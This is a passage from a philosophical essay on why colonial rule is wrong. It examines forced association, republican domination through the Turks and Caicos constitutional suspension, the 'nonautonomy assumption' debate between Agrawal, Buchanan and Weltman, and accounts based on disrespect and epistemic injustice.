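Renzo developed this account because he thinks the "forced association" view covers too much. His counterexample is Russia's annexation of Crimea from Ukraine in 2014. The official referendum result was 96.77 per cent in favour, but Russian troops had already secured the peninsula and most observers consider the result unreliable. Renzo treats the annexation as a clear case of forcing people into an association, but he writes that "we would not call it an instance of colonialism" and adds that no commentator on Crimea had done so. He concludes that forced association cannot be the distinctive wrong of colonial rule.

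Scholars now describe Russia's conduct as colonial or imperial. E-International Relations' *Russia's Status as a Colonial Power* says the full-scale war that Russia began in February 2022 combines conquest and mass atrocities with settler colonialism, and traces Russian aggression back to the seizure of Crimea. *Decolonizing minds in the "Slavic area," "Slavic area studies," and beyond* argues that the annexation of Crimea should already have made the Russian state's imperial nature obvious.

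Inkstick's *Imagining Empire, Part I* reports two explanations from the scholar Maria Mälksoo for why people were slow to see Russia in this way. The first is that colonial studies concentrated on the racial hierarchies that Europeans imposed overseas. The second is that people thought of the Eastern European nations that had regained their independence as distinct from the peoples still under Russian rule. If Mälksoo is right, the silence about Crimea that Renzo reported may have had more to do with the habits of the discipline than with the nature of the annexation. Moore had already included land empires in her 2016 classification, before Renzo wrote, so annexing a neighbour's land did not obviously fall outside the subject.

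These writers show that Renzo cannot assume everyone agrees that Crimea is not a colonial case, and his objection to forced association depends on that agreement. They do not show that he misreported what people said before 2019. Not all of them call the annexation colonial, since "imperial" is a broader word and the charge of settler colonialism concerns the war since 2022.

He could choose another example. Germany annexed Alsace and part of Lorraine in 1871 over the protests of their deputies in the French National Assembly, and people seldom list the region among Germany's colonies. This example would still show that "forced association" covers some cases we do not usually call colonial. Ypi might accept this and answer that annexation and colonial rule wrong people for the same reason. That answer is enough if we are looking only for a per se wrong, as Weltman takes Renzo to be, but Renzo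 insists on a wrong distinctive to colonialism.

Renzo's distinction between controlling a community's will and destroying it still holds, because it does not depend on what we call either one. But if Russian rule in Crimea is colonial, his account describes only one form of colonial rule. He could broaden the account to cover any foreign rule that disables a community's agency, but it would then lose the distinctiveness he wanted.

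### Unjust, divided and stateless communities

Renzo's requirement that a group be reasonably just seems to bring back Valentini's doubt about whether many colonised societies qualified. He addresses part of this doubt when he considers peoples who already lived under local tyrants. If one hypnotist controls you and a stronger one takes over, the second also wrongs you, because you still have an interest in running your own life. Renzo thinks colonisers wrong a tyrant's subjects in the same way, provided they still have an interest in deciding together and are able to do so.

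We can reconcile this with the requirement of justice by separating a group's decisions from its members' claim to make them. If parents decide to beat their children, a neighbour may stop them, but he does not gain the right to choose the children's school. Likewise, outsiders might be entitled to stop a kingdom's slave trade without being entitled to govern the kingdom. Renzo does not draw this distinction, but his reply about tyrants seems to depend on it.

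Renzo insists that local tyranny and colonial rule are different wrongs. A tyrant violates his subjects' individual right to take part in government, whereas a coloniser violates a people's right to be free from external interference. He thinks a tyrant's decisions still belong to the community, which suffers from an internal malfunction. This implies that Qaddafi's decisions were Libya's own, which is an uncomfortable thing to tell Libyans. Renzo admits that people without a vote may not much care whether a foreigner or a compatriot has taken it from them.

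Altman and Wellman give unjust states less protection from invasion. They think most existing states have no right against armed intervention, and that intervening in an illegitimate state is permissible if the risk to human rights is proportionate to the abuses the intervention can be expected to prevent. Many precolonial kingdoms would presumably have had no such right either. Their view permits outsiders to stop abuses, but not to stay and rule people who are able and willing to run a legitimate state. A colonial power could again claim, however, that its subjects were not yet able to do so, as the mandatory powers did.

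Peoples without a state are easier to include, since people can make binding decisions through a council of elders or by following a prophet. Holder, in *Self-Determination as a Basic Human Right*, argues that the human right of peoples to self-determination is the same right that underpins the rights of states, and that a people does not need a state to have it. She draws on the experience of many indigenous groups, who found that outsiders who refused to respect the group also failed to respect its members.

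Renzo is less clear about which colonised people still formed a group agent. He says they did so by obeying the law, paying taxes and cooperating with officials, even unwillingly. Yet he also says that a group agent's members must be committed to deciding together, which unwilling obedience does not show. He would do better to look for the community outside the colonial administration, in village assemblies, customary courts or an independence movement. People who keep these going under foreign rule are still trying to decide things together.

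Weltman (2019), in *Helping Buchanan on Helping the Rebels*, argues that Renzo's analogy between individuals and groups also points to crucial differences between them. One is especially relevant to divided societies. A hypnotised woman has a single mind before the hypnotist arrives, but the inhabitants of a territory may have several ways of making decisions together, or none. Before British rule, the Hausa, the Igbo and the Yoruba had various political institutions but no common Nigerian one. Renzo can therefore say that Britain subverted the agency of each community that had such institutions, but not that it subverted a Nigerian collective agency, because none existed yet. If some families in the territory answered to no chief and joined no council, they had no collective agency for Britain to subvert, even though a British district officer could still give them orders.

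## The view that it placed peoples under another's unchecked power

Some philosophers think it was wrong to place people under a district officer who could give them orders, even if he was considerate and gave few. These philosophers are republicans in an old sense of the word, meaning they hold that people are free only if nobody has unchecked power over them. They call being subject to such power domination. Writers on colonialism often use the word for control that somebody actually exercises, as Ronald Horvath did in a 1972 definition that Butt quotes. In the republican sense, a ruler can dominate people without ever using his power.

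### The kindly master

The philosopher Philip Pettit, who did much to revive this idea, relies on the example of a slave whose kindly master lets him do whatever he likes. Nobody interferes with the slave, but he needs his master's permission for everything he does. In the interview *What Is Republicanism?* (Groupe d'études géopolitiques, 2024), Pettit traces the example to Roman republicans. They thought a slave was unfree simply because he had a master, whereas the law protected a citizen from such power in the choices central to human life. Pettit follows the idea through the cities of medieval Italy and the Dutch and English republics to the American and French revolutions. Several of these republics held slaves or colonies, so their citizens evidently did not think everyone was entitled to this freedom.

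Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, sets out Pettit's definition of domination before attacking it. On this definition, one agent dominates another to the extent that he has a power to interfere in her choices that she does not control. She controls that power if he can use it only on terms she imposes. Pettit called objectionable interference "arbitrary" in his early work and later "uncontrolled".

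On this definition, someone can interfere with you without dominating you. Suppose a man who wants to drink less gives a friend the key to his alcohol cabinet and makes her promise to return it only 24 hours after he asks. When she makes him wait, she is following his instructions. She would be dominating him if she made him wait because he had annoyed her, or because she had decided for herself that it would do him good.

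A doorkeeper who can shut any door in front of you dominates you even if he is very unlikely to do it. Pettit thinks the doorkeeper's good character makes no difference, because freedom requires "independency of the will of others, even the goodwill of others". His conscience doesn't help either, since a person who believes it is wrong to interfere may still do so out of weakness or malice. Only an external check can end the domination, for example by taking away his option to shut the doors.

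Domination also affects how people behave. A slave does well to flatter his master and keep his favor, and Pettit thinks anyone who needs to do this is not free. Mill saw something similar in India, where officials tended to trust their most servile informants.

A government can protect people from private masters and still dominate them. According to Pettit, citizens avoid this if each has an equal share in controlling the government. They exercise control through elections, and ultimately through their readiness to protest and rebel if the government ignores them. They do not control a government that can withdraw their influence at will.

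The benign colony fails this test because its subjects have no share in control. The contented colony also fails, because its subjects cannot change or end foreign rule, even though they endorse it. For Pettit, they are in the same position as people who live under a kindly master.

### From persons to peoples

Early republicans thought states could be unfree in the same way. In *On the Uses of Republican Theory*, Enroth quotes the historian Quentin Skinner, who describes a free state as one that can act on the general will of its citizens because it does not depend on anyone else's will. On this view, a citizen could be free only in such a state. One practical reason is that if a foreign power can dissolve your parliament, your vote gives you only as much control as that power allows.

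In *The Globalized Republican Ideal*, Pettit asks that states not dominate their own people and that no outside agency dominate a people, considered as a corporate body. These agencies include other states, international bodies and multinational corporations. Both the East India Company's rule and the Crown's would therefore violate his ideal, which could also apply to a company with a decisive lead in AI.

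Laborde and Ronzoni, in *What is a Free State?*, argue that globalisation has released forms of unchecked power that let foreign states and private bodies dominate formally independent countries. *Free states for free citizens!?* describes them as holding that states need international institutions to avoid dominating one another, but must keep control of those institutions. Other republicans favour a more dispersed system or even a world federation. The dispute matters to former colonies because an international body strong enough to protect Chad from France might also be able to dominate Chad.

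Pettit holds that only representative states have a claim against domination from outside. This limit would exclude most precolonial kingdoms, along with most of the states that conquered them. In *The Domination of States* (2016), Dorothea Gädeke rejects the limit. She argues that anyone who dominates a state, representative or not, also dominates its people, at least in their power to form their own political order. She denies that promoting the freedom of individuals can justify such domination.

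When a tyranny's subjects welcome a foreign takeover, on Pettit's view the tyrants' state has no claim against the invaders, although the invaders still dominate their new subjects if they give them no control over the government. Gädeke can add that the subjects lose something too. They might one day have overthrown the tyrants and written their own constitution, and now they would need the invaders' permission to write one.

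### Arbitrary violence in the Caribbean

Bufacchi (2017), in *Colonialism, Injustice, and Arbitrariness*, uses republican ideas to explain colonial history. He criticises Moore, Valentini and Ypi for acknowledging colonial violence but then setting it aside as incidental to colonial rule. He thinks the way colonisers used violence reveals the kind of power they had.

His evidence comes mainly from the English sugar colonies. In 1661 the Barbados Assembly passed an act on governing enslaved Africans. The Assembly recognised that they needed protection from the "Arbitrary, cruell and outrageous wills" of some masters, yet the act let masters punish them almost as they pleased. A master who killed someone while punishing them faced no penalty. He risked a fine for a wanton killing, but could easily evade it. In the Leeward Islands, a law of 1675 was meant to make owners pay compensation for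 the people they had "frivolously" killed.

Thomas Thistlewood lived in Jamaica from 1750 to 1786, first as an overseer and then as a small landowner, and his diaries record what this power allowed. He invented tortures for enslaved people who stole food, and he sexually exploited 138 enslaved women. The historian Trevor Burnard, whom Bufacchi follows, argues that slave owners used such acts to show who was in control.

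These laws also illustrate Pettit's requirement of an external check. The Barbados Assembly represented the planters, so the masters had set the limits on their own power.

Bufacchi calls arbitrariness "not a contingent but an inherent feature of colonial domination" and finds it both in the decision to invade and in the unconstrained power that follows. He accepts that extreme violence is contingent, because other injustices involve it too, but he thinks colonisers' arbitrary use of it is distinctive of colonialism.

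Bufacchi's evidence supports a claim about how colonial rule was practised more than a claim about colonial rule as such. He chose the Caribbean because he thinks the logic of colonialism developed there almost unhindered, but such an extreme case cannot show what every colony must be like. Most of the evidence also concerns the private power of masters over people they had brought from Africa. Bufacchi answers that slavery was integral to the colonial project and that the Taíno of Jamaica suffered similarly under the Spanish. But slaveholders in the United States and Brazil kept much the same power for decades after independence, so this power did not depend on colonial rule.

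Bufacchi's better argument for the general claim is that an outside group imposes power relations on people who cannot constrain it. This would be true even of a League of Nations mandate in which nobody was whipped. The wrong would then be the lack of a check, and the Caribbean would show how much an unchecked power can do. That wrong would still not be distinctive of colonies. Bufacchi contrasts colonial violence with violence in democracies, where rules constrain it, but a dictator's violence against his own people can be as arbitrary as a planter's.

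### The Turks and Caicos Islands

A recent British case is a better test of the idea because it involved almost none of the cruelty. The Turks and Caicos Islands are a British territory south-east of the Bahamas with a few tens of thousands of people. Their 2006 constitution made a British governor responsible for defence, external affairs, internal security and the regulation of international finance. On most other matters he had to follow the advice of a cabinet drawn mainly from an elected House of Assembly.

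In July 2008 the governor appointed Sir Robin Auld, a former English appeal judge, to investigate allegations of corruption among the islands' elected politicians. In his interim report of February 2009, Auld found a high probability of systemic corruption and a government that was close to a standstill and could not pay many of its bills. On 16 March, according to Hansard's *Written Statements* (2009), British ministers told Parliament that they intended to suspend parts of the constitution. The chapter on fundamental rights and the provisions on the courts would largely remain, but the governor would take over the powers of the islands' ministers.

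*The Turks and Caicos Islands Constitution (Interim Amendment) Order 2009* (2009) followed two days later. It came into force on 14 August, after Auld delivered his final report and the Court of Appeal in London rejected a challenge. Global Issues' *Britain Suspends Constitution of Turks and Caicos Islands* (2009) quotes the governor's announcement that the assembly was dissolved with immediate effect. The Order also removed the right to trial by jury.

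The UK government then set eight conditions for a return to elected government, including new rules on public finance and on the sale of Crown land. William Hague judged that the islands had met seven of them (UK government, *Foreign Secretary statement announces elections in the Turks and Caicos Islands*, June 2012). The islanders voted on 9 November 2012, and the UK government welcomed the return of democratic government in *Election results in the Turks and Caicos Islands* (2012).

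Britain's legal power to do all this came from the *West Indies Act 1962*. Section 5 allows the Crown to make "such provision as appears to Her expedient" for the government of the colonies it covers. This is close to what Pettit (1997) meant by arbitrary power, which is the power to interfere subject only to one's own judgement.

Michael Misick, who had been premier until March 2009, asked the courts to stop the Order. The High Court's decision in *Misick, R (on the application of) v Secretary of State* (2009) shows how little the law limited the government. Lord Justice Carnwath held that courts could review such a power in principle, but that in practice they could question it only in the most exceptional circumstances. The right of peoples to self-determination did not help Misick, because Parliament had never made it part of domestic law. He also relied on the right to free elections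 in the European Convention on Human Rights. The government told the court that if it brought the Order into force, it would stop applying that article to the islands, which it could do without asking Parliament.

Parliament did not have to approve the Order either. The Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Turks and Caicos Islands Constitution (Interim Amendment) Order* (2009) says there was no provision for further parliamentary proceedings. The Office had consulted the governor and "relevant advisers" in the territory. The Order would lapse after two years unless Britain extended it, but the islanders waited more than three years for an election.

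On Pettit's account, Britain dominated the islanders well before 2009, because it already had this power when it left them alone. They had an elected government between 2006 and 2009 because Britain allowed it, and this would have been true even if Auld had found nothing wrong. The elections of 2012 did not end the domination. Britain issued the new constitution under the same Act, and *Turks and Caicos Islands Constitution Order 2011* (2011) let the governor choose the day it took effect. Hague also said that Britain would keep enough control over the islands' finances to protect itself as guarantor of their loans.

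A defender of the suspension could say that Britain was the islanders' only protection against their own ministers. The Independent reported in 2009 that local opposition leaders had complained about corruption to the governor and a British minister, who had both ignored them. The leaders then turned to a parliamentary committee, which found "a palpable climate of fear" on the islands. If elections could not restrain the ministers, the ministers were dominating the islanders too.

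Republicans can accept all of this. They can even agree with the High Court that, if Auld's findings held up, Britain would be open to serious criticism for failing to act. They object that the islanders had to rely on London to judge well. Officials ignored the opposition's warnings, and the islanders had no power to make them act or to stop London when it did act.

Which check would have ended Britain's domination depends on how domination is defined. The political theorist Frank Lovett, whom Bufacchi quotes, counts power as arbitrary to the extent that no effective and commonly known rules, procedures or goals constrain it from outside. By this standard, Parliament might have ended the domination by replacing the word "expedient" with a list of grounds for suspension, a firm time limit and full review by the courts. Pettit's definition requires more, because the islanders themselves would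 have to control the power. For example, a law might allow a suspension only if they approved it in a referendum, and let them end it the same way. Like the friend with the key to the alcohol cabinet, Britain would then hold its power only on terms the islanders controlled.

Pettit's standard seems better suited to colonies. A Parliament that can write strict rules for the islands can also relax them, and the islanders elect none of its members. A legal right to independence would help, but it would be slow to use in an emergency, and Britain had dissolved the assembly that might have asked for it.

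### Strong neighbours and possible coalitions

Many countries have power over others that no statute gives them. The United States could probably conquer Canada if it wanted to, and Canadians rely at least partly on its not wanting to. If that is domination, Canadians have the same complaint against the United States as the islanders had against Britain, and the theory no longer explains what was wrong with having a colony.

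Simpson argues that the problem affects every individual too. He imagines three masters and a slave. No master can interfere with the slave on his own, but any two can together. One master is ready to attack, and the other two are too kind to join him. Simpson thinks each of the kind masters plainly dominates the slave, who is safe only as long as neither changes his mind. If the hostile master also becomes kind, the slave is safer, but he still depends on the masters' goodwill and still has reason to please them.

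Simpson gives a more realistic version set in an Indian village. A young Dalit, a member of a caste that others regard as untouchable, draws water from a well that upper castes also use. He could fight off one attacker but not two, and an angry Brahmin is looking for someone to help attack him. Later the whole village comes to reject the caste system, and the young man no longer thinks about danger. The villagers could still overpower him if they joined forces, and only their moral convictions stop them. Since Pettit says that conscience is no protection against domination, Simpson concludes that Pettit must call the young man unfree, along with everyone else who lives among other people.

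Pettit could reply that only a single agent can dominate someone. Niko Kolodny has proposed a test that would support this reply, although he does not endorse the republican view. An agent has the relevant power if he would succeed in interfering should he decide to, with everybody else's will held fixed as far as possible. No villager passes this test once the others have rejected caste, because nobody would help him.

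Simpson thinks Pettit cannot give this reply. In Pettit's theory, the people control their government because they could resist it together, even when they aren't doing so. If their unused ability to unite counts as power over ministers, it should also count as power over a lone man at a well.

Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, answer that Simpson has misunderstood the theory. On their reading, he thinks republicans need both a law that robustly protects individuals and a people who control the state by working as a team. Republicans certainly need such a law, but it is less clear that they need the teamwork. Voters, courts, journalists and protesters can each restrain a government even if they cannot agree on a common victim.

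Ingham and Lovett treat the objection as a collective action problem. A crowd can use its strength only if enough of its members expect the others to join in. A villager who expects his neighbours to defend the rules has a reason not to start an attack, whatever his conscience tells him. If that is right, people can restrain one another through rules they jointly enforce. This seems true of a settled society, but it is a matter of degree, because such expectations can collapse. Moen (2023) concludes in *Freedom and its unavoidable trade-off* that republican freedom might be possible, but that its demand for protection is too vague to settle the question.

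The objection does less damage to the case against colonial rule than to Pettit's general theory. Britain could remove the islands' government with an Order and a proclamation. Britain easily passes Kolodny's test, because it needed no partner and its officials were already in place. An American government that wanted to annex Canada would have to break treaties, fight a war and deal with Canada's allies. These checks are imperfect, and a republican should probably admit that Canada is less free than it would be with a weaker neighbour. But on Pettit's definition, domination comes in degrees, and a colony is near the top of the scale.

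Kolodny thinks republicans have misidentified the complaint. In his view, we object to standing below other people in a hierarchy, and exposure to their power matters mainly as a part of that. This explains why the slave has a complaint against his kindly master, who still ranks above him. It also explains why the young man in the reformed village seems to have no complaint. His neighbours could gang up on him, but he could equally join them in ganging up on somebody else, and nobody in the village ranks above anyone else.

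The diagnosis fits the Turks and Caicos Islands well. London could dismiss the islands' ministers, while the islanders had no comparable power over London's. Its implications are less clear for Canada, which is much weaker than the United States but does not take orders from it. Kolodny can say that unequal strength alone does not make one people the inferior of another. Republicans will answer that a country may have every mark of equal rank and still have to consider what its neighbour will tolerate. Both accounts condemn the benign colony, so that case gives us no reason to prefer one to the other.

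### Dictatorships and equal votes

Domination, as defined, does not require the dominating power to be foreign. Qaddafi dominated the Libyans as thoroughly as a colonial governor would have, and on Laborde and Ronzoni's view a private body can dominate an independent state. Domination is therefore a poor candidate for the distinctive wrong of colonial rule, and Butt's worry about definitions that make almost every unequal relation colonial would apply to it. A republican could limit the account to cases in which one people dominates another and governs its territory, but this would only repeat the definition of colonial rule without identifying a further wrong.

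Subjection to another's unchecked power is a much stronger candidate for what made colonial rule wrong in itself. If colonial rule is the subjugation of a people, that people cannot control the power that rules them. The republican account explains why this is objectionable even when the rulers do everything right.

The account's verdict is less certain when the colonized have equal votes in the ruler's parliament. In the enfranchised annexation, each Libyan has the same share in controlling the French government as a voter in Lyon. Pettit says that a citizen cannot demand more than an equal share, because a larger one would give her power over her fellow citizens. The Libyans also belong to the French people, which governs itself. On this account, the annexation is still wrong, because the Libyans had no control over whether France took their country. But there are much weaker grounds for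 objecting to French rule afterwards, and the same is true of the Swedish takeover of Canada.

A republican could object that the Libyans can be outvoted on everything that matters to them, as the Irish could at Westminster. But a single voter in Lyon cannot block a law either. If an equal share is enough for control, France does not dominate the Libyans, and if control requires the ability to stop a decision, every large democracy dominates its citizens.

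The case of the Turks and Caicos Islands suggests that a veto can check a ruling state's power better than a seat in its parliament can. If Britain had given the islanders a seat in the House of Commons but left the 1962 Act as it was, they would have had one member among about 650, and ministers could still have dissolved their assembly whenever it seemed expedient. If Britain had instead given them a veto over changes to their constitution, it would have lost its unchecked power to suspend their government, even if they had no seat at Westminster.

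## The view that it treated peoples as inferior

If Kolodny is right that people object to unchecked power mainly because it ranks them below others, then perhaps colonial rule was wrong because colonisers treated the colonised as inferior. Philosophers who say this mean different things by it. Some mean believing that the colonised were incompetent, while others mean breaching the rules by which a community makes its decisions, or showing contempt for its culture and knowledge. A governor could do one of these without doing the others.

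### Peoples as children

In *The Fundamental Wrong of Colonialism*, Agrawal and Buchanan (2025) argue that the fundamental wrong was the colonisers' assumption that the colonised could not manage their own affairs, which put them in the position of minors or mentally incompetent adults. They call this the "nonautonomy assumption" and argue that it grounded or facilitated the other wrongs. Mill stated it openly when he wrote of peoples in their "nonage", as did the Covenant of the League of Nations when it described peoples not yet able to stand by themselves.

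The most serious of the other wrongs, in their view, were severe economic injustice and practices of humiliation. The assumption that colonized peoples were inferior could license both. If colonizers regarded adults as children, they could justify selling their land without asking them, as a guardian may sell a child's property without the child's permission. European settlers in Africa and Asia also called their grown male servants "boys", and a settler who did not think of them as men would not have seen this as an insult.

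Agrawal and Buchanan accept that depriving colonised peoples of collective self-determination was also a serious wrong, and that the assumption of inferiority encouraged colonisers to do it. But they think denying people's autonomy is more basic than denying them political self-management. Someone who considers a woman unfit to decide how to farm or raise her children is unlikely to think her fit to choose a government.

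They therefore fault Ypi, Stilz and Renzo for focusing on defects in colonies' political structure. In a passage that Weltman quotes, they write that such views "do not convey the full extent of colonial humiliation" or the lasting damage to how formerly colonised people see themselves. For example, a theory about who made the laws in French Algeria explains little about the harm to a man who grew up ashamed of his parents' language.

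They also claim that only their account makes sense of two related ideas, internal colonialism and neocolonialism. EBSCO's *Internal Colonialism* describes the first as a dominant ethnic or racial group controlling other groups in the same country as if they were colonies, and gives the historical treatment of American Indians and African Americans in the United States as examples. In neocolonialism, powerful states keep an objectionable influence over formally independent countries. In both cases, the stronger party may still regard the weaker as incapable, whether or not there is a colony.

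This is an advantage over Renzo's account, which does not count bribery or economic pressure as colonial rule. But Agrawal and Buchanan go too far when they say the political accounts make these ideas unintelligible. Ypi criticises France's hold over its former colonies and condemns the subjection of domestic minorities for the same reason she condemns colonies. Stilz thinks indigenous peoples in the United States can have a claim to their own institutions. Besides, a foreign bank that ruins a poor country with bad loans may consider the country's finance minister competent but desperate.

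Under Buchanan's 2004 test, the foreign government of a benign colony could be legitimate if it protected basic rights by decent means. The account now lets him add that its officials still committed the fundamental wrong of colonial rule if they ruled because they thought their subjects were like children.

Calling this wrong fundamental raises a problem, however. Agrawal and Buchanan write that the assumption of inferiority was itself "grounded in inequalities of power that persist today". If the assumption is more fundamental than humiliation because humiliation was grounded in it, a republican will ask why unequal power is not more fundamental still. Agrawal and Buchanan could answer that unequal power is only a circumstance, and that the wrong begins when the powerful draw conclusions from it about the weak. For Pettit, unchecked power is already domination before anyone draws conclusions.

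### Did they change the subject?

In a February 2026 reply, Weltman first charges that Agrawal and Buchanan have changed the subject. Agrawal and Buchanan notice that many regimes outside the colonies also meet Ypi's, Stilz's and Renzo's descriptions of the wrong. They think it would be uncharitable to read the three as claiming to have found something unique to colonial rule. So they read them as discussing either the fundamental wrong or the most serious of the wrongs that depend on it, and find their accounts inadequate.

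Weltman calls this a false dichotomy, because a writer may be looking for something wrong with colonialism in itself, whether or not that wrong is unique to colonialism. Ypi, Stilz and Renzo all want to explain what would be wrong with even a benign colony. If they write little about humiliation, it is because they are looking for a wrong that would exist without it.

This part of the reply succeeds, although Renzo is indeed looking for a wrong that is distinctive of colonial rule. Weltman thinks that colonial rule is wrong only for its effects, so he is defending the legitimacy of the question the three theories address, not the theories themselves.

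He also says that a benign colony would presumably lack the nonautonomy assumption, but this seems backwards. Someone who governs people for their own good, without their agreement, usually thinks he knows better than they do, while a plunderer needs no opinion about whether his victims can run their own lives. The assumption is still not a per se wrong, but we should most expect to find it in well-meaning colonies.

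### Virginia, Algeria and Korea

Weltman argues that Agrawal and Buchanan answer their own question wrongly, even if Ypi, Stilz and Renzo were asking a different one. He finds their definition of a fundamental wrong unclear, and takes them to mean the wrong that supposedly legitimised the most serious of the other wrongs. On any plausible reading, he says, typical and terrible cases of colonial rule should involve the fundamental wrong, and he offers three in which the wrong they identify was missing, at least at first.

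In 1606 James I gave a group of Englishmen a charter to found colonies in Virginia. They had to send him a fifth of the gold and silver they mined and a fifteenth of the copper, and the colonies would also help England compete with Spain. The charter called the inhabitants "Infidels and Savages". But it let the colonists issue a coin to make bargaining with the inhabitants easier. Weltman infers from this that the English saw them as rational people capable of economic activity.

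Weltman's quotation from the *Charter of Virginia* stops just before the words that count most against him, which express the hope that the colonists will bring these people "to human civility, and to a settled and quiet government". The drafters evidently thought that the inhabitants had no such government and needed the English to give them one. *Virginia's Third Charter*, of 1612, likewise speaks of "reclaiming of people barbarous to civility and humanity". Weltman could answer that the drafters thought the inhabitants untaught rather than incapable. But colonisers who compared peoples to children also thought them untaught, and generally expected them to learn.

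The coin proves little, because people trade with those they consider unfit to govern. The lawyer Raza Saeed, in *So, what's wrong with colonialism*, quotes Vitoria on the suggestion that the American peoples were "so close to being mad" that they could not run a proper commonwealth. Vitoria raised this as a possible argument without committing himself to it, and he plainly did not think it ruled out trading with them.

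Weltman's second case is the French invasion of Algeria. The pretext was a quarrel about debts in which the dey of Algiers, who governed for the Ottomans, hit the French consul in the face. Charles X also wanted to present his monarchy as the Christian defender of civilisation against Muslim tyranny. Weltman argues that the French would have found the blow less insulting if they had thought of Algerians as children.

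But the man who struck the blow was the dey, the ruler of Algiers. A French minister could take offence at him and still think that the farmers the dey taxed were incapable of governing themselves. Charles's talk of tyranny suggests, if anything, that he thought they needed rescuing. The case does show that France had several motives for invading that did not depend on any view of Algerian abilities.

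Korea is Weltman's best case. Japan wanted to protect its sovereignty by controlling the surrounding territory, and to play a larger part in world affairs. Its colonial government clashed with Japanese settlers, who objected when officials treated Koreans as potential citizens rather than barbarians. But a potential citizen is someone who is not yet ready to be a citizen, much as a child is a potential adult. Korea had still not elected any members of the Japanese parliament when Japan's rule ended in 1945.

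So none of the three cases clearly lacks the assumption. They are better evidence that it was not why these states went abroad, which Agrawal and Buchanan can accept. They can use Saeed's distinction between what drove colonial expansion, such as the desire for markets and cheap labour, and the wrong at its core. On Weltman's own reading, the fundamental wrong is the one that supposedly legitimised the others, so the case of Korea depends on how officials justified ruling it, not on why Japan wanted it. Agrawal and Buchanan could give this reply, though they do not seem to have published one.

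The removal of the Cherokee is a better case for Weltman. By 1830 they had a written constitution, courts and a newspaper, so evidence of their competence was available to anyone who doubted it. The Chief Justice of the United States nevertheless compared American Indian nations to wards under a guardian in 1831, and in 1838 soldiers drove the Cherokee west on a march that killed thousands. Their white neighbours wanted the land. When people keep a belief despite such evidence because it is useful, the belief looks more like an excuse for the other wrongs than their source. An excuse can still be important, because voters may approve of guardianship when they would not approve of robbing people they saw as competent adults.

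The aftermath of the Boer War supports the opposite side. Britain conquered two southern African republics founded by the Boers, who were Dutch-speaking settlers, and more than 20,000 Boer civilians died in British camps. By 1907 Britain had given both territories self-government. But the 1902 peace treaty had postponed any decision on votes for black Africans until after self-government, which in practice left the decision to white voters. Strategy and gold may explain the war, but the nonautonomy assumption more easily explains why Britain trusted the people it had just been fighting and not the majority of the population. The assumption seems to explain who remained under colonial rule, and for how long, better than it explains why colonisers came.

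### Breaking a community's own rules

Disrespect need not involve any belief about the people one disrespects. Valentini sketches an account of this kind when she considers what might be wrong with the Swedish takeover of Canada, though she does not commit herself to it. She calls an action "de facto disrespectful" if it counts as disrespect where it happens. Breaking rules that people there accept normally counts. Examples are handing a waiter a cash tip in Japan, jumping a queue in Britain, and ignoring a decision of the Governing Body at an Oxford or Cambridge college. A tourist who tips a waiter in Tokyo is being rude even if he greatly admires the waiter.

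Valentini then points out that the will of a political community is made up of rules of this kind. A proposal becomes Canada's decision because it has gone through procedures that Canadians accept, many of which are in their constitution. Sweden breaks those rules if it takes control of Canada without Canada's consent, even if every Swede thinks highly of Canadians' political abilities. This sets back each Canadian's interest in not being disrespected, so a normative individualist can object without supposing that Canada matters apart from its members.

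Nobody has a legitimate interest in having others obey unjust rules, even if a community accepts them. In a village that accepts caste, people may consider it disrespectful for a Dalit to draw water from the upper castes' well, but he wrongs no one by doing it. Similarly, a tyrant has no legitimate complaint that invaders ignored his country's established procedure for making decisions if that procedure was to let him decide. Valentini therefore says that a takeover is disrespectful in the relevant sense only if the community was reasonably just. Since she doubts that many colonised communities were, she does not think that this wrong was distinctive of colonial rule.

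Her limit is stricter than her examples require. For tipping and queuing, she asks whether the *rule* is consistent with justice, but for takeovers she asks whether the whole community is. A kingdom might keep slaves and also have a village council that settled grazing disputes fairly. By the test she applies to queues, a district officer who overruled that council would wrong the villagers, whatever else was wrong with the kingdom. She could reply that a council from which slaves were absent was not a just procedure either. That would be true of many councils, but we would have to check each one, and some colonised people would probably still have the complaint.

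The account has more trouble explaining what is wrong with colonial rule once its subjects accept it. If Sweden governed Canada for a century, Canadians might come to accept the new constitution, and a Swedish minister who followed it would then break no accepted rule. The subjects of the contented colony already endorse foreign rule, so their rulers do not disrespect them in this sense, even though the subjects can never dismiss those rulers. Valentini might be content with that, because her topic was the takeover. But anyone who thinks the contented colony is wrong needs a different account of why.

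### Whose knowledge counted

Saeed argues that colonisers did deeper damage than insult by denying that the colonised were people who knew things, whose laws, histories and ways of understanding the world had to be taken into account. Philosophers call this sort of wrong epistemic injustice. Miranda Fricker distinguishes two kinds in a well-known analysis. A jury commits testimonial injustice when it discounts a witness because of her race. Hermeneutical injustice occurs when prejudice has kept a group from contributing to a society's shared ideas, so its members cannot make some part of their lives understood. Before anyone spoke of sexual harassment, for example, many women could not explain to an employer what was wrong.

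Saeed thinks that colonial rule went beyond both of Fricker's injustices. A society that commits them can in principle recognise them as failures and correct them, but colonial societies were founded partly on denying other people's knowledge, and sometimes their existence. Saeed's clearest example is *terra nullius*, the legal doctrine that a territory belonged to no one, which Australian courts did not reject until the Mabo case of 1992. People had lived in Australia for tens of thousands of years, so lawyers could call it empty only by first deciding that these people, or their laws, did not count.

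According to Saeed, this denial also distinguishes colonial rule from annexation, since Russia annexed Crimea in order to include its population, whereas France took Algeria and kept the Algerians out of the political community. This is a useful correction to Renzo, who has to say that Algeria came to look more like an annexed territory as Algerians gained votes, because a settler who despised his Algerian neighbours in 1930 could go on despising them after they had the vote. But the contrast with Crimea is too simple. In 2016 Russia banned the Mejlis, the representative assembly of the Crimean Tatars, which casts doubt on the claim that it meant to include them.

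Saeed writes that without this foundation, the massacres, forced removals and seizures of land would not have happened, "at least not so readily". That qualification makes the claim much easier to believe, because the British colonised New Zealand without pretending that the land was empty. They made a treaty with the Māori chiefs, which assumed that the chiefs had authority to give away. One could still find an epistemic injustice in what followed, when British officials acted on the English text and gave little weight to the chiefs' understanding of the Māori one. But not listening to people is less extreme than denying that they were there.

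Colonial rule was also not the only system that treated peoples as inferior. Saeed finds the same wrong in apartheid South Africa, the segregated United States and many postcolonial states' treatment of their minorities. Saeed replies that a wrong can still be distinctive of colonial rule if colonial rule would not have been what it was without that wrong, but greed would also meet this standard.

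### A state for one culture

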